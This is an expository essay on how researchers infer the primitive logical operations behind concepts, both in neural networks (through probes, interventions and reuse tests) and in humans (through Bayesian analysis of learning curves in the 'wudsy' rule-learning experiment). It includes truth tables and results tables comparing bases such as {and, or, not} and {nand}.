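# Identifying the logical operations that a neural network's internal features compose

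## Logical operations, network features and what makes an operation primitive

A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the network gives the right outputs for its examples. Suppose the examples are coloured shapes, and the network has learned to answer yes to everything that is red or square. To do this, it combines information about colour and shape. It might contain something that works like "or", build the same result from "and" and "not", or store the answers case by case. Psychologists have asked the same question about people. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) inferred the operations behind human concepts from how people learn different rules. Researchers studying a network have a further source of evidence, because they can read and alter every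 number inside it.

### Activations and features

When a network processes an input, each unit in a layer produces a number, called its activation. The activations of a layer with *d* units are the coordinates of a point in a *d*-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input, such as redness, that the network represents in these activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual view, in which features correspond to directions in this space. The point for a red square lies far along both the red direction and the square direction, and neither direction has to line up with the axis of a single unit.

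Treating features as directions is an approximation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week around a circle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats directions as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. An operation can take a feature as its argument whether the feature lies along a line or around a circle, so the logic doesn't depend on this approximation.

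### Connectives and quantifiers

A connective is an operation that takes truth values and returns a truth value. "Not" takes one, while "and" and "or" take two. A truth table defines a connective by listing its result for every combination of inputs. Xor ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and nand ("not and") is false only when both inputs are true.

| Object | red | square | red and square | red or square | red xor square | red nand square |
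|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| red circle | true | false | false | true | true | true |
| blue square | false | true | false | true | true | true |
| blue circle | false | false | false | false | false | true |

Each of the four rows can take either value, so two features allow 2⁴ = 16 truth tables. A rule's extension is the set of cases it picks out. For example, the extension of "red or square" is the first three objects.

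A quantifier takes a property and a set of objects. "Exists" returns true if the property holds of at least one object in the set, and "for all" returns true if it holds of every one. Piantadosi and colleagues combine quantifiers with relations, as in "there exists a red object of the same shape as this one". For a fixed set of three objects, "there exists a red object" means "the first is red or the second is red or the third is red", and "for all" becomes a chain of "and". When the number of objects has no fixed limit, no single chain covers every case, so quantifiers can express what "and" and "or" alone cannot.

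### Why outputs cannot reveal the basis

A basis is a set of primitive operations from which one builds all the formulas under discussion. The familiar basis is {and, or, not}. The basis {nand} has a single member, and it is enough to recover the other three:

- not A = A nand A
- A and B = (A nand B) nand (A nand B)
- A or B = (A nand A) nand (B nand B)

In the other direction, A nand B is equivalent to not (A and B). Replacing one connective at a time therefore converts a formula from either basis to the other without changing its truth table.

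If one network's internal steps match a formula in {and, or, not}, and a second network's steps match the translation of that formula into {nand}, the two networks give the same output for every possible object. A researcher therefore can't tell them apart by collecting more outputs.

Outputs can still rule out a basis that is too weak. The connectives {and, or} cannot express "not red" from the features red and square, because changing an input from false to true in a formula with only those connectives never changes the result from true to false. This conclusion depends on the starting features, since a system that already has a feature for "not red" would not need negation to express it. Piantadosi and colleagues similarly note that connectives without quantifiers cannot express "tallest". Beyond such exclusions, they argue, expressive power never settles which operations are primitive.

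### What counts as simple

Formula length is the number of symbols in the shortest formula for a concept, counting connectives and mentions of features and leaving out brackets. Piantadosi and colleagues write xor in the standard basis as

(red and not square) or (not red and square)

which mentions features four times. A slightly shorter version, (red or square) and not (red and square), also has four mentions but needs only one "not", for eight symbols in all. If xor is itself in the basis, the formula is just

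red xor square

with two mentions and three symbols, exactly as long as "red or square". The same way of counting gives these lengths:

| Concept | {and, or, not} | {nand} | {and, or, not, xor} |
|---|---|---|---|
| not red | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| red and square | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| red or square | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| not both red and square | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| red xor square | 8 | 11 | 3 |

Changing the primitives can change which of two formulas is shorter, as well as their lengths. "Not both" is shorter than "both" in {nand}, but longer in {and, or, not}. Piantadosi and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's argument that what counts as simple in induction is not purely objective. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, comes close to an objective measure, but they note that it is fixed only up to an additive constant. For formulas of three or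 eight symbols, that constant can be larger than the difference in length. Experiments can still make use of the dependence on primitives. If learners prefer short formulas and find xor harder than "or", that is evidence that they lack xor as a primitive.

The choice of starting features matters as much as the choice of connectives. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Given whose turn it is, the two descriptions carry the same information. A stone is black exactly when "mine" and "black to move" are both true or both false, which is the negation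 of xor. An analyst needs this formula to convert either description into the other. Ownership looks like the better starting point for this network because the linear probes predicted it more accurately.

Formula length is also an imperfect measure of how many operations a network needs. A written formula has to repeat "red nand square" wherever it occurs, but a network can compute it once and send the result to two places. A network can therefore compute xor in four nand steps instead of the five in the written formula.

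### Four claims about an operation in a network

An operation is primitive for a system if the system has it available as a unit, and does not build it from other operations each time. Primitive doesn't have to mean innate. Piantadosi and colleagues allow that the primitives of adults may include operations they learned earlier in life, and training could likewise produce primitives in a network. But a network's parts carry no labels, so one has to decide what observation would count as finding an operation "available as a unit". People who say that a network "has" conjunction may be making any of four claims:

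- Expressible: some formula containing "and" matches the network's outputs.
- Decodable: a probe can predict the result of the conjunction from the activations.
- Used: changing that result inside the network changes the output in the way the conjunction predicts.
- Reused: one component performs the conjunction on different arguments, say red and square on one occasion and blue and circle on another.

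The equivalence of bases already shows that expressibility establishes little. Decodability establishes more, but only about what information is present, not about how the network uses it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. Its brain might carry detailed, easily decoded information about the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find the food. Similarly, a network that only has to report colour could also carry information about shape. A probe might then predict "red and square" from the network's activations even though the network never conjoins the two, and the probe may be computing the conjunction itself.

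Lee and colleagues turn this into two separate conditions. A network linearly represents a feature at some location if a function *Wh* + *b* predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance, where *h* is the list of activations at that location and *W* and *b* are fixed numbers. The network uses that representation if replacing *h* with a suitably altered version produces the corresponding change in output. Both conditions hold only relative to a particular model, location, feature and set of inputs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls a failed probe poor evidence that information is absent. For example, Baker and colleagues note that the retina's signals contain information about the identity of objects, but not in a form that a linear decoder can extract.

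Evidence that a network uses a component does not establish which operation the component performs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Suppose that a researcher silences a component and the network stops recognising red squares. The component may have computed the conjunction of "red" and "square", carried "red" alone, or passed along an answer that earlier layers had computed. To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher needs to state the operation in advance and derive what should change and what should not. A weak effect is also ambiguous, because later components in language models can partly compensate for disabled ones.

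Many different logical explanations of a network can pass even strict causal tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute xor. They counted 56 formulas, up to a depth of three, that are equivalent to xor and use only and, or and not. They tested two candidate algorithms by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network, and the outputs agreed every time for both. They also found 85 subnetworks that computed xor on their own, and each allowed an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its units as logic gates. The median number of these readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five.

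These are toy networks, and nobody has shown that large language models have this problem to the same degree. The xor network also had only one pair of inputs, so it couldn't show whether any part of it would perform its operation on other inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. This mildly supports the idea that using the same units for more tasks narrows down what the units do, although all the gates took the same two inputs.

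A high activation could stand for true or for false, an ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues set aside by convention. This matters for logic in particular because swapping true and false at both inputs and the output of an "and" component turns its truth table into that of "or". The claim that a component performs "and" therefore always depends on how its inputs and output are interpreted. Researchers have to justify that interpretation separately, for instance by checking which activations go with red objects and how later layers respond to the result.

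### A working test, tried on three mechanisms

A reasonable working test of a primitive is that one component performs the operation on different arguments and the rest of the network uses the results. Both conditions are needed because the first rules out special-purpose units and the second rules out mechanisms that the network doesn't use.

The objects in Piantadosi and colleagues' experiment came in three shapes, three colours and three sizes, making 27 kinds. A network could store a separate answer for each kind in a lookup table. Its outputs would match "red and square" perfectly, a probe could decode the result, and the network would use the stored entries. But if a researcher changed the entry for the small red square, the answer for the large red square wouldn't change. No component takes colour and shape as arguments, so the table doesn't combine them with a logical operation. Participants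 saw sets of one to five different objects, and 27 kinds yield 101,583 such sets, so a table for a quantified rule such as "there exists a red object" would need that many entries. This makes a pure table less likely for quantified rules, but doesn't exclude one.

A unit that responds only to "red and square" is harder to classify. Suppose it receives 1 from the red feature when red is present and 1 from the square feature when square is present, and switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5. It has exactly the truth table of "and", and if the network relies on it, silencing it will stop the network from recognising red squares. But its connections are fixed, so it cannot conjoin blue with circle. A network that covers all nine pairs of three colours and three shapes this way has nine units and no shared component. Although each unit computes a conjunction, it seems better to say that the network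 has nine conjunctive features than that it has an operator, because the nine units don't help it recognise a new combination such as "purple and square". Training has to build another unit for that.

Now suppose the network has two slots, machinery that can copy any feature's value into either slot, and a single unit that switches on when the sum of the slots exceeds 1.5. This mechanism passes the test. Disabling the unit should abolish every conjunction and leave answers about single features intact. A pair of features that never occurred together in training should also give the right result immediately.

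A mechanism might accept colours and shapes but not sizes, so anyone claiming reuse should state the range of arguments tested. It might also compute "and" by using a shared nand component twice, in which case nand passes the test and "and" is a composite. The component might be a unit, a direction or a whole circuit. Hu and colleagues recommend treating that choice as a hypothesis, which seems right here because an operation that looks scattered across single units may look shared at the level of directions.

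### Why one might expect reusable operators

The requirement of reuse comes from the language-of-thought tradition, which holds that thinking uses a system of mental symbols that combine by rules, as words do in sentences. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, list logical operators among the six typical properties of such a system, and treat negation as the same operator whatever proposition it negates. This sameness makes general inference possible. A thinker can move from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" for any A and B, because the step depends only on the operators. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, model concepts as stable functions that people can apply to new objects and recombine to describe new situations.

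None of this means a network must work that way. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs, and with nine pairs of colour and shape, nine dedicated units are enough to get every output right. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues themselves note that a very simple network can use one unstructured node to express a whole proposition, such as "John smokes". Networks can also combine contents without discrete symbols, for example through tensor products, which multiply a vector for a role by a vector for whatever fills it. In their view, this simulates composition but does not preserve the identity of the original elements. A network built on such products might still conjoin new pairs correctly, and a researcher who looked only for a separate "and" unit could miss the operation.

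## Inferring primitives from human learning curves

Two people who have learned the same rule give the same answers, even if they built it from different logical operations. But they may have needed different numbers of examples to learn it and made different early mistakes. If people prefer short formulas, these differences depend on their primitives, the basic operations they build rules from, because the primitives determine which formulas are short. A learning curve, which records accuracy as examples accumulate, can therefore provide information about people's primitives that their final answers do not.

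### From difficult rules to long formulas

In 1961 the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared how quickly people learned categories of objects with three two-valued features. There are eight kinds of object, and 70 ways to choose four of them as members of a category. These reduce to six types if we ignore which feature is which and which of its values counts as true. Participants were fastest to learn the type that depends on a single feature, followed by the xor of two features. They were slowest to learn the type in which every object's membership depends on all three features.

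Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that formula length explains such rankings. His participants learned to tell members of a "species" of amoeba from non-members, using features that included the shape and size of the nuclei, according to Chater (2000) in *The logic of human learning*. The categories covered three or four features and had two, three or four members. They tended to be harder to learn when their shortest formula in {and, or, not} was longer. According to Szymanik, in *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought*, formula length accounts for about half of the variance in Feldman's data. That is a good result for a single number, but it depends on assuming that the basis is {and, or, not}.

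A ranking by length also doesn't predict what someone will answer after, say, four examples. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, supplied a model that does. Their Bayesian rule learner considers many formulas at once and weighs each formula *h* by

P(*h* | labels) ∝ P(*h*) × P(labels | *h*)

Here P(*h*) is the prior, which is usually higher for shorter formulas, and P(labels | *h*) is the probability of the observed labels if *h* is the rule. To judge a new object, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the formulas that are true of it. The model agreed well with human judgements in several well-known experiments, but it assumed that people represent every rule as an "or" of "and"s, a format called disjunctive normal form. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that this assumption is a psychological hypothesis. They set out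 to test such assumptions by running the same kind of learner with different bases and formats.

### How a basis changes the number of examples needed

The choice of primitives affects which rules a learner's prior favours. Suppose a learner has narrowed a rule down to "red or square" and "red xor square", and each symbol in a formula halves its prior probability. With the primitives {and, or, not}, "red or square" has three symbols and the formula that Piantadosi and colleagues write for xor has nine, so the prior favours "or" by 2⁶ = 64 to 1. If xor is also a primitive, both formulas have three symbols and the prior is even.

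The two rules disagree only about red squares, so other objects can't help the learner choose between them. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong. The label "false" on a red square then has probability 0.95 under xor and 0.05 under "or", which favours xor by 19 to 1. Each further red square with that label multiplies the odds by 19 again:

| Red squares seen, all labelled false | Basis {and, or, not} | Basis with xor added |
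|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 to 1 for "or" | even |
| 1 | 3.4 to 1 for "or" | 19 to 1 for xor |
| 2 | 5.6 to 1 for xor | 361 to 1 for xor |

A learner without xor as a primitive should therefore switch rules after two red squares, and a learner with it should switch after one. Using the slightly shorter, eight-symbol formula for xor lowers the starting odds to 32 to 1 but doesn't change either number of squares.

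A difference of one object is hard to detect in one person, who may also guess or lose concentration. But a change of basis changes the relative odds of many pairs of formulas, so small differences should add up over many people and rules.

### The "wudsy" experiment

Piantadosi and colleagues told participants that "wudsy" was a word in an alien language and asked them to work out its meaning. Participants saw a set of one to five objects, judged whether each was wudsy, and then saw the right answers. Whether an object was wudsy could depend on the other objects in its set. Answered sets stayed on the screen as new ones appeared, much as examples stay in a language model's prompt. After a mistake, participants had to wait five seconds. Each person made about 75 judgements over 25 sets.

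The study had 1,596 participants, recruited online, and 108 concepts. The researchers chose the concepts by hand, ranging from "blue" and "circle or blue" to "the unique largest" and "every other object with the same shape is blue". For each concept they made two fixed sequences of sets, and about 20 people worked through each sequence. Because those 20 people saw the same examples, the researchers could compare their answers with a model's predictions judgement by judgement. Overall accuracy was 78%, compared with 56% for people who only guess at the right rate.

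Some patterns are visible without a model. Participants found "circle and blue" easier to learn than "circle or blue", an asymmetry psychologists had known since the 1960s. They also found "blue or green", which involves only color, easier than "circle or blue", which involves both shape and color. "Circle or blue" fell in the easiest third of the concepts and "circle xor blue" in the middle third. Quantified concepts were not always hard, and participants quickly did well on "one of the smallest". But no concept in the hardest third had a simple Boolean formula.

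Piantadosi and colleagues give several reasons not to read the primitives directly off this ranking. Chance accuracy varies between concepts. If a rule is true of 30% of objects, guessing "true" 30% of the time gives 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% correct, while for a rule that is true of half the objects, guessing "true" half the time gives 50%. People can also score well with the wrong rule, such as "one of the largest" when the correct rule is "the unique largest". The examples may also be more informative about one rule than another. "Circle and blue" is true of fewer objects than "circle or blue", so each positive example rules out more alternatives. Even a learner with no preference between "and" and "or" might therefore find "and" easier.

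Asking people directly didn't work either. Participants described their rule after sets 5, 10 and 25, but those whose rule was "the unique tallest" and those whose rule was "one of the tallest" both wrote "tallest".

### The model of the learner

A grammar gives the model its prior over formulas. The grammar starts with a placeholder for a truth value and applies replacement rules until no placeholders remain. One rule replaces a placeholder with "and" plus two new placeholders, and another replaces it with a feature of the object. Each replacement has a probability, and the probability of a formula is roughly the product of the probabilities of the replacements that build it. Longer formulas take more replacements, so they tend to be less probable. A simple version of this prior halves the probability with each added symbol.

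The prior of Piantadosi and colleagues differs from the simple version in two ways. Connectives and features can have unequal weights, so "and" can be more probable than "or". Using a kind of feature also makes it more probable later in the same formula. In the grammar they fitted to the Boolean data, shape, colour and size each have a weight of about 2, so the first feature in a formula is a shape with probability 2/6. Using a shape adds 1 to the weight of "shape", which raises the probability that the next feature is a shape to 3/7, or 0.43. This makes "circle or triangle" more probable relative to "circle or blue". If all weights start at 1, the prior is the same as in the 2008 model of Goodman and colleagues.

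Several more parameters describe how the learner treats the examples:

- Noise: with probability *α* a label follows the rule, and otherwise it comes from a random process that ignores the rule.
- Response bias: that random process produces "true" with probability *γ*.
- Memory: the *k*-th most recent set counts for 1/*k*ᵇ as much as the latest one, with separate values of *b* for positive and negative examples.

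In these terms, the 5% label noise of the xor example corresponds to *α* = 0.9 and *γ* = 0.5, since half of the random labels are right by chance. But the values of *α* and *γ* that best matched the participants were both near one half, so the model treats about half of the labels as random. A red square labelled false would then favour xor by only 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1, and it would take four of them to overturn odds of 64 to 1. The memory exponent *b* was around 1, so a set ten places back had about a tenth of the weight of a recent one. Positive examples lasted longer in memory than negative ones.

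This learner makes systematic mistakes before reaching the right answer. For "there exists a smaller blue object", it first picks out the objects of the largest size, then moves to "there exists a smaller object", and only later arrives at the full rule. Each early guess is a short formula that fits most of the examples so far. Participants also tended to make the same mistakes on the same objects. Piantadosi and colleagues consider many of these errors reasonable conclusions from too little data. The errors are also useful evidence about the primitives, since a different basis would make different early guesses short.

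### Working backwards from people's answers

The learner infers rules from labels, and the experimenters infer the weights in the learner's grammar from people's answers. Piantadosi and colleagues use Bayes's rule for both inferences, so one Bayesian model is nested inside another. The two can fail independently. For example, people might not learn in a Bayesian way even if Bayesian statistics is a good way to analyse their answers.

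To connect the two models, the experimenters assume that the learner model's probabilities predict the proportion of participants who give each answer. If the learner model gives "wudsy" a probability of 0.7 for some object, then about 70% of participants should answer yes. If 14 of 20 do, and the set contains only that object, the probability of their answers is proportional to 0.7¹⁴ × 0.3⁶. Multiplying such terms over all sets and concepts gives the likelihood of the whole experiment for any choice of weights, noise, bias and memory. The experimenters then search for the values that make this likelihood high.

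Averages like these hide how individuals learn. Many participants made errors up to some point and then answered almost perfectly, which suggests that they suddenly found the rule. Because they found it at different times, the average rises smoothly. The model fits the average but doesn't show whether a person considers one rule at a time or many.

The experimenters fitted each grammar to one of the two sequences for every concept and scored it on the other. The score is the held-out log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to answers not used in the fitting. It is negative, and values closer to zero are better. Scoring on new sequences guards against favoring a grammar only because it has more weights to adjust. The procedure compares only grammars that the experimenters wrote in advance, so it may miss the best possible one.

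### Which connectives fit best

Piantadosi and colleagues obtained the following scores for the purely Boolean concepts. "Implies" is false only when its first input is true and its second is false. "Iff" ("if and only if") is true when both inputs have the same value, so it is the negation of xor. Conjunctive normal form is an "and" of "or"s, the reverse of disjunctive normal form.

| Language | Held-out log-likelihood | Variance explained, single answers | Variance explained, average accuracy per concept |
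|---|---|---|---|
| and, or, not, implies, iff ("full Boolean") | −16,296.84 | 88% | 60% |
| and, or, not, iff | −16,305.13 | 88% | 64% |
| and, or, not in conjunctive normal form | −16,332.39 | 89% | 69% |
| and, or, not in disjunctive normal form | −16,343.87 | 89% | 66% |
| and, or, not | −16,426.91 | 87% | 70% |
| and, or, not, implies | −16,441.29 | 87% | 70% |
| nand | −16,815.60 | 84% | 61% |
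| nor | −16,859.75 | 85% | 58% |
| full Boolean, no preference for short formulas | −19,121.65 | 77% | 6% |
| similarity to earlier sets | −23,634.46 | 55% | 15% |

The clearest result is that nand scores about 519 points lower than the full Boolean language, even though it can express all the same rules. Learning curves can therefore separate bases that no amount of data on finished rules could distinguish. The gap looks smaller when measured by variance explained in single answers, which is 84% for the nand learner and 88% for the full Boolean learner. Any reasonable set of connectives predicts most of what people do in this task, so the evidence about primitives comes from the remainder.

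The preference for short formulas also matters. Without it, the full Boolean learner still explains 77% of the variance in single answers, presumably because the examples rule out so much, but only 6% of the variance in how hard the concepts are. This is what we should expect if primitives affect difficulty through the prior.

The model in the last row of the table stores earlier sets and labels new ones by their similarity to those. It did far worse than any language with connectives. This is evidence against learning purely by similarity, though perhaps weaker evidence than it appears, because psychologists usually define such models for single objects, and Piantadosi and colleagues had to devise their own way of matching the objects in one set to those in another.

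The ranking at the top of the table is much less clear. Piantadosi and colleagues compared the languages pairwise on every held-out answer. The full Boolean language was significantly better than nand, nor and the language that adds only "implies". It was not significantly better than plain {and, or, not}, either of the normal forms, or the language that adds only "iff". When they repeated the whole analysis, which took about 50 processor-days each time, the order of the top four changed from run to run, but those four stayed ahead of the rest. Their conclusion that people probably have more connectives than and, or and not therefore rests on the scores and the repeated runs, not on the significance test. However, plain {and, or, not} has a higher average accuracy per concept than the full language, at 70% against 60%.

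The normal forms contain only "and", "or" and "not", yet they score around 90 points higher than the free combination of the same three connectives. Adding "iff" improves the score by about 120 points. Restricting how connectives combine can therefore improve the fit nearly as much as adding a connective. If plain {and, or, not} fits a learning curve badly, the poor fit alone doesn't show whether the list of primitives is wrong or the rules for combining them are.

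### Xor, "iff" and degrees of being primitive

Xor shows that the method is promising but that its signal can be small. Piantadosi and colleagues didn't test a language with xor as a primitive, but they did test "iff", which is xor's negation. With "iff" available, xor can be written as "not (red iff square)", which has four symbols. Under the simplified prior, the odds in favour of "red or square" over xor fall from 64 to 1 to 2 to 1, and a single red square is again enough to make the learner switch. The languages with and without "iff" do seem to differ most on concepts that need xor, but even there, according to the paper, the predicted learning curves are not very far apart.

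"Implies" makes it hard to draw a line between primitives and other operations. The full Boolean language gives it a weight of about 0.001, which lowers the log-probability of a formula that uses it by around 7 points. Piantadosi and colleagues estimate that a learner would make up for this penalty by getting 10 to 15 more objects right over the experiment. A learner can therefore still favor a formula with a rare operation if it fits the examples well enough. Adding "implies" to the language with "iff" improved the score by 8 points, but adding it to {and, or, not} made the score 14 points worse. The main text also describes "iff" as a low-probability operation that improves the fit, but the appendix gives it substantial weight, so "implies" is the better example.

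Primitiveness, as this method measures it, seems best treated as a matter of degree. A weight near zero means people rarely use the operation as a unit. A weight of exactly zero would mean they don't have it, but no finite experiment can distinguish zero from a very small weight. Piantadosi and colleagues concede that the weights don't settle which primitives are "in" the language, so they compare whole languages.

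In principle, adding an operation to a language cannot worsen its fit to the answers it was trained on, because the new operation's weight can shrink towards zero. If the held-out score falls, either the added weight captured something peculiar to the training sequences or the search missed the best values. A flawed search is a plausible explanation for differences of 8 or 14 points, since the researchers had to approximate an infinite space of formulas with a finite sample.

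### Quantifiers

Connectives alone can describe one object at a time, but they cannot compare it with the rest of its set. For the remaining concepts, Piantadosi and colleagues added relations such as "same shape" and "larger than", along with a way to build new properties inside a formula. The rule "there is another blue object of the same shape" then becomes

exists *y* among the others: blue(*y*) and same-shape(*x*, *y*)

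where *x* is the object that the participant is judging. On top of this they added up to four groups of quantifiers, in all 16 combinations:

- First-order quantifiers: "exists" and "for all", which range over objects.
- "At most one" object has the property.
- Exact counts: exactly one, two or three objects have it.
- Second-order quantifiers, which range over properties, as in "there is a colour that all the objects have".

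"Exists" and "for all" can express all of these, but sometimes the formula is long. For example, "exactly one object is blue" becomes "there is a *y* that is blue, and every *z* that is blue is identical to *y*". Making the count a primitive replaces this formula with one symbol.

| Quantifiers added to the full Boolean language | Held-out log-likelihood | Variance explained, single answers |
|---|---|---|
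| exists, for all, at most one | −79,023.25 | 66% |
| exists, for all, at most one, exact counts | −79,096.47 | 66% |
| exists, for all | −79,329.61 | 65% |
| exists, for all, at most one, second-order | −79,347.52 | 65% |
| at most one | −79,463.06 | 64% |
| exact counts | −80,392.52 | 63% |
| none, and no relations | −81,844.53 | 58% |
| none | −82,342.76 | 57% |
| second-order | −82,745.12 | 56% |

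These scores cover all the concepts, so they are not comparable with those in the table of connectives. Adding "exists" and "for all" improved the score in all eight comparisons, whichever other quantifiers were present. Adding second-order quantifiers made it worse in all eight. The best language was significantly better than the second-best, although Piantadosi and colleagues caution that the order near the top depends partly on how they split the data.

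It is again hard to say which first-order quantifier people have. "At most one" alone scores almost as well as "exists" and "for all" together. One reason may be that it can replace "exists" in many of these concepts. Since every object has the same shape as itself, "another object has the same shape as *x*" is equivalent to "it is not the case that at most one object has the same shape as *x*". A learner with either quantifier can express the rule briefly. The evidence that people quantify over objects is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular quantifier.

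The result on second-order quantifiers is also narrower than the name suggests. The experiment had three colours, so "there is a colour that all the objects have" means only "all are blue, or all are green, or all are yellow". Piantadosi and colleagues accept that this falls short of real second-order logic. They conclude that people don't find it natural to *learn* rules this way in such a task, but think people could probably learn them in other situations.

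The best language explains 66% of the variance in single answers here, compared with 88% for Boolean concepts, partly because people never learned many of the quantified rules. For the rule "blue, and another object has the same shape", participants may have just used "blue", which gives the right answer most of the time. A language without quantifiers predicts that behaviour just as well. The languages' predictions differ on rules that people did learn, such as "there is another object with the same colour". At first, the learners with and without quantifiers fit the human curve equally well, because there are too few examples to justify a quantifier. Later the human curve keeps rising, as the learner with quantifiers predicts, and the purely Boolean learner falls behind. There were relatively few such clear cases, so the evidence for quantifiers in human learning comes from a smaller part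 of the data than the number of concepts suggests.

### The features that the analysis takes for granted

Every language in the comparison starts from the same features of shape, colour and size. The experiment cannot test this choice because it includes no language with other features.

An analyst who starts with the wrong features may attribute to the connectives, or to their weights, an effect that comes from the features. For example, participants found "size 3 or size 2" and "size 2 or size 1" easier than "size 3 or size 1". The three rules are true of equally many objects on average, and their shortest formulas are equally long, since each amounts to "not" plus the remaining size. The fitted grammar can account for the difference through its weights, which make "size 2" less probable than the other two features, and so make "not size 2", the equivalent of "size 3 or size 1", less probable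 too. But people might instead represent size by thresholds, such as "larger than the smallest". Each easy rule would then be a single feature, while the hard one would need a connective. Both accounts predict the same order of difficulty, but with different numbers of logical steps.

### What the results imply about thinking

The experiment measures which operations adults use naturally when learning rules from examples, not which operations they can understand. Piantadosi and colleagues remark that anyone reading about nand can represent it, even if it predicts learning curves badly. Natural languages typically have words for only two of the sixteen two-place connectives, "and" and "or", but in *Unsaid thoughts*, Lobina, Demestre and colleagues (2022) found that participants could learn invented words for connectives that ordinary language has no word for. People can evidently learn a connective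 that they don't spontaneously use as a unit.

*Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023), a commentary on the article by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, points out that children under about five struggle to learn categories based on even the simplest logical rules. It adds that adults, too, find rule-based reasoning harder than they should if they had logical operators built in. This is a serious objection to the claim that "and" and "or" are innate, but a weaker one to the claim that adults have them as primitives, since adults could have acquired them. A child could also have "and" and still fail to learn a rule, because learning it requires finding out which of many features matter and keeping earlier examples in mind.

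### Testing the method on simulated learners

Nobody can look up which primitives a person uses, so a recovery test applies an inference method to a system whose primitives are known. In *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2023) simulated learners with many different languages and asked whether an experimenter could identify each language from the learners' answers.

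In the set-up Szymanik describes, objects have four features with two values each, which gives 16 kinds of object and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible categories. There are 358 languages, each a set of two-place connectives that together can express every category. In one design, a simulated participant sees 1, 5, 10 or 15 members of a category and decides which of the remaining objects belong to it. In another, the participant goes through all 16 objects, judging each one and then learning the right answer. The second design is closer to the wudsy experiment because it tracks the course of learning and includes negative examples. After up to 250 participants, the simulated experimenter calculates how probable each language is.

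Carcassi and Szymanik found that the experimenter can, in principle, accurately recover the vast majority of the languages. Success depended heavily on the design, though, and languages with fewer connectives needed less data. It also helped to have more participants and learners with a stronger preference for short formulas. When that preference was strong and the experimenter followed learning object by object, the experimenter could identify most languages and rarely misidentified one. Choosing each object to be as informative as possible did not help further.

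In the xor example, the strength of the preference affects whether this test can separate the two bases. If a weaker preference reduces the odds of 64 to 1 to their square root, 8 to 1, a learner without xor needs only one red square, at 19 to 1, to overturn them. A learner with xor as a primitive also needs one red square, so the two bases predict the same switch and the test can't separate them. If a stronger preference raises the odds to their cube, 64³ to 1, the learner without xor needs five red squares, and the bases are easy to tell apart.

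This is slightly worrying for the human results. When Piantadosi and colleagues fitted the strength of the prior to the data, it usually came out weaker than their grammars implied. They also concluded that people have a rich language with redundant connectives, but simulated languages were easier to identify when they had fewer connectives. In a rich language most categories already have a short formula, so adding or removing one connective probably changes the length of few formulas. That would fit the human comparison, where the richest languages, at the top of the ranking, were the hardest to separate.

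The simulated participants were also ideal subjects for the method. They were Bayesian rule learners whose prior depended on the shortest formula for each category, and the experimenter analysed their answers with the same model. Szymanik expects that recovering a language from real people will be much harder. The simulations show that learning data contain enough information to identify the primitives of such a learner. If a system learns in some other way, the same calculation will still pick out a best-fitting language, even if the system has no logical primitives. Comparing the fit with that of other kinds of learner, as the wudsy experiment did with a similarity model, helps guard against this error, but only for the alternatives tested.

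## Learning curves during training, and where the human method fails

A neural network also learns rules from labelled examples, so one can plot its progress during training and check whether rules with longer formulas take longer to learn. However, the simulated learners in the recovery test preferred short formulas, whereas an ordinary network doesn't use formulas at all. Training by gradient descent changes the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its errors. The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when each step uses only a few examples. One has to know which rules are easy to learn by gradient descent before inferring a network's primitives from its training curves.

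### Every category of four features

Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, compared formula length with learning effort for all 65,536 categories from the recovery test, in which objects have four two-valued features. For each category they trained 25 small networks from random starting weights, more than 1.6 million networks in total. Each network had four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units, and one output for its confidence that an object belonged to the category. They trained each one for 400 epochs (passes through the examples).

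They measured effort by the average loss over all of training. The loss on an object is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the right answer. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. A network that learns a category early therefore has a low average loss.

Carcassi and Szymanik started from nine logical operators: not, and, or, nand, nor, xor, iff, "implies" and the negation of "implies". Of the 512 possible sets, 468 can express every category, and merging those with identical formula lengths leaves 358 languages, as in the recovery test. For each language, they ranked the categories by the length of their shortest formula and compared this ranking with the ranking by effort. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical.

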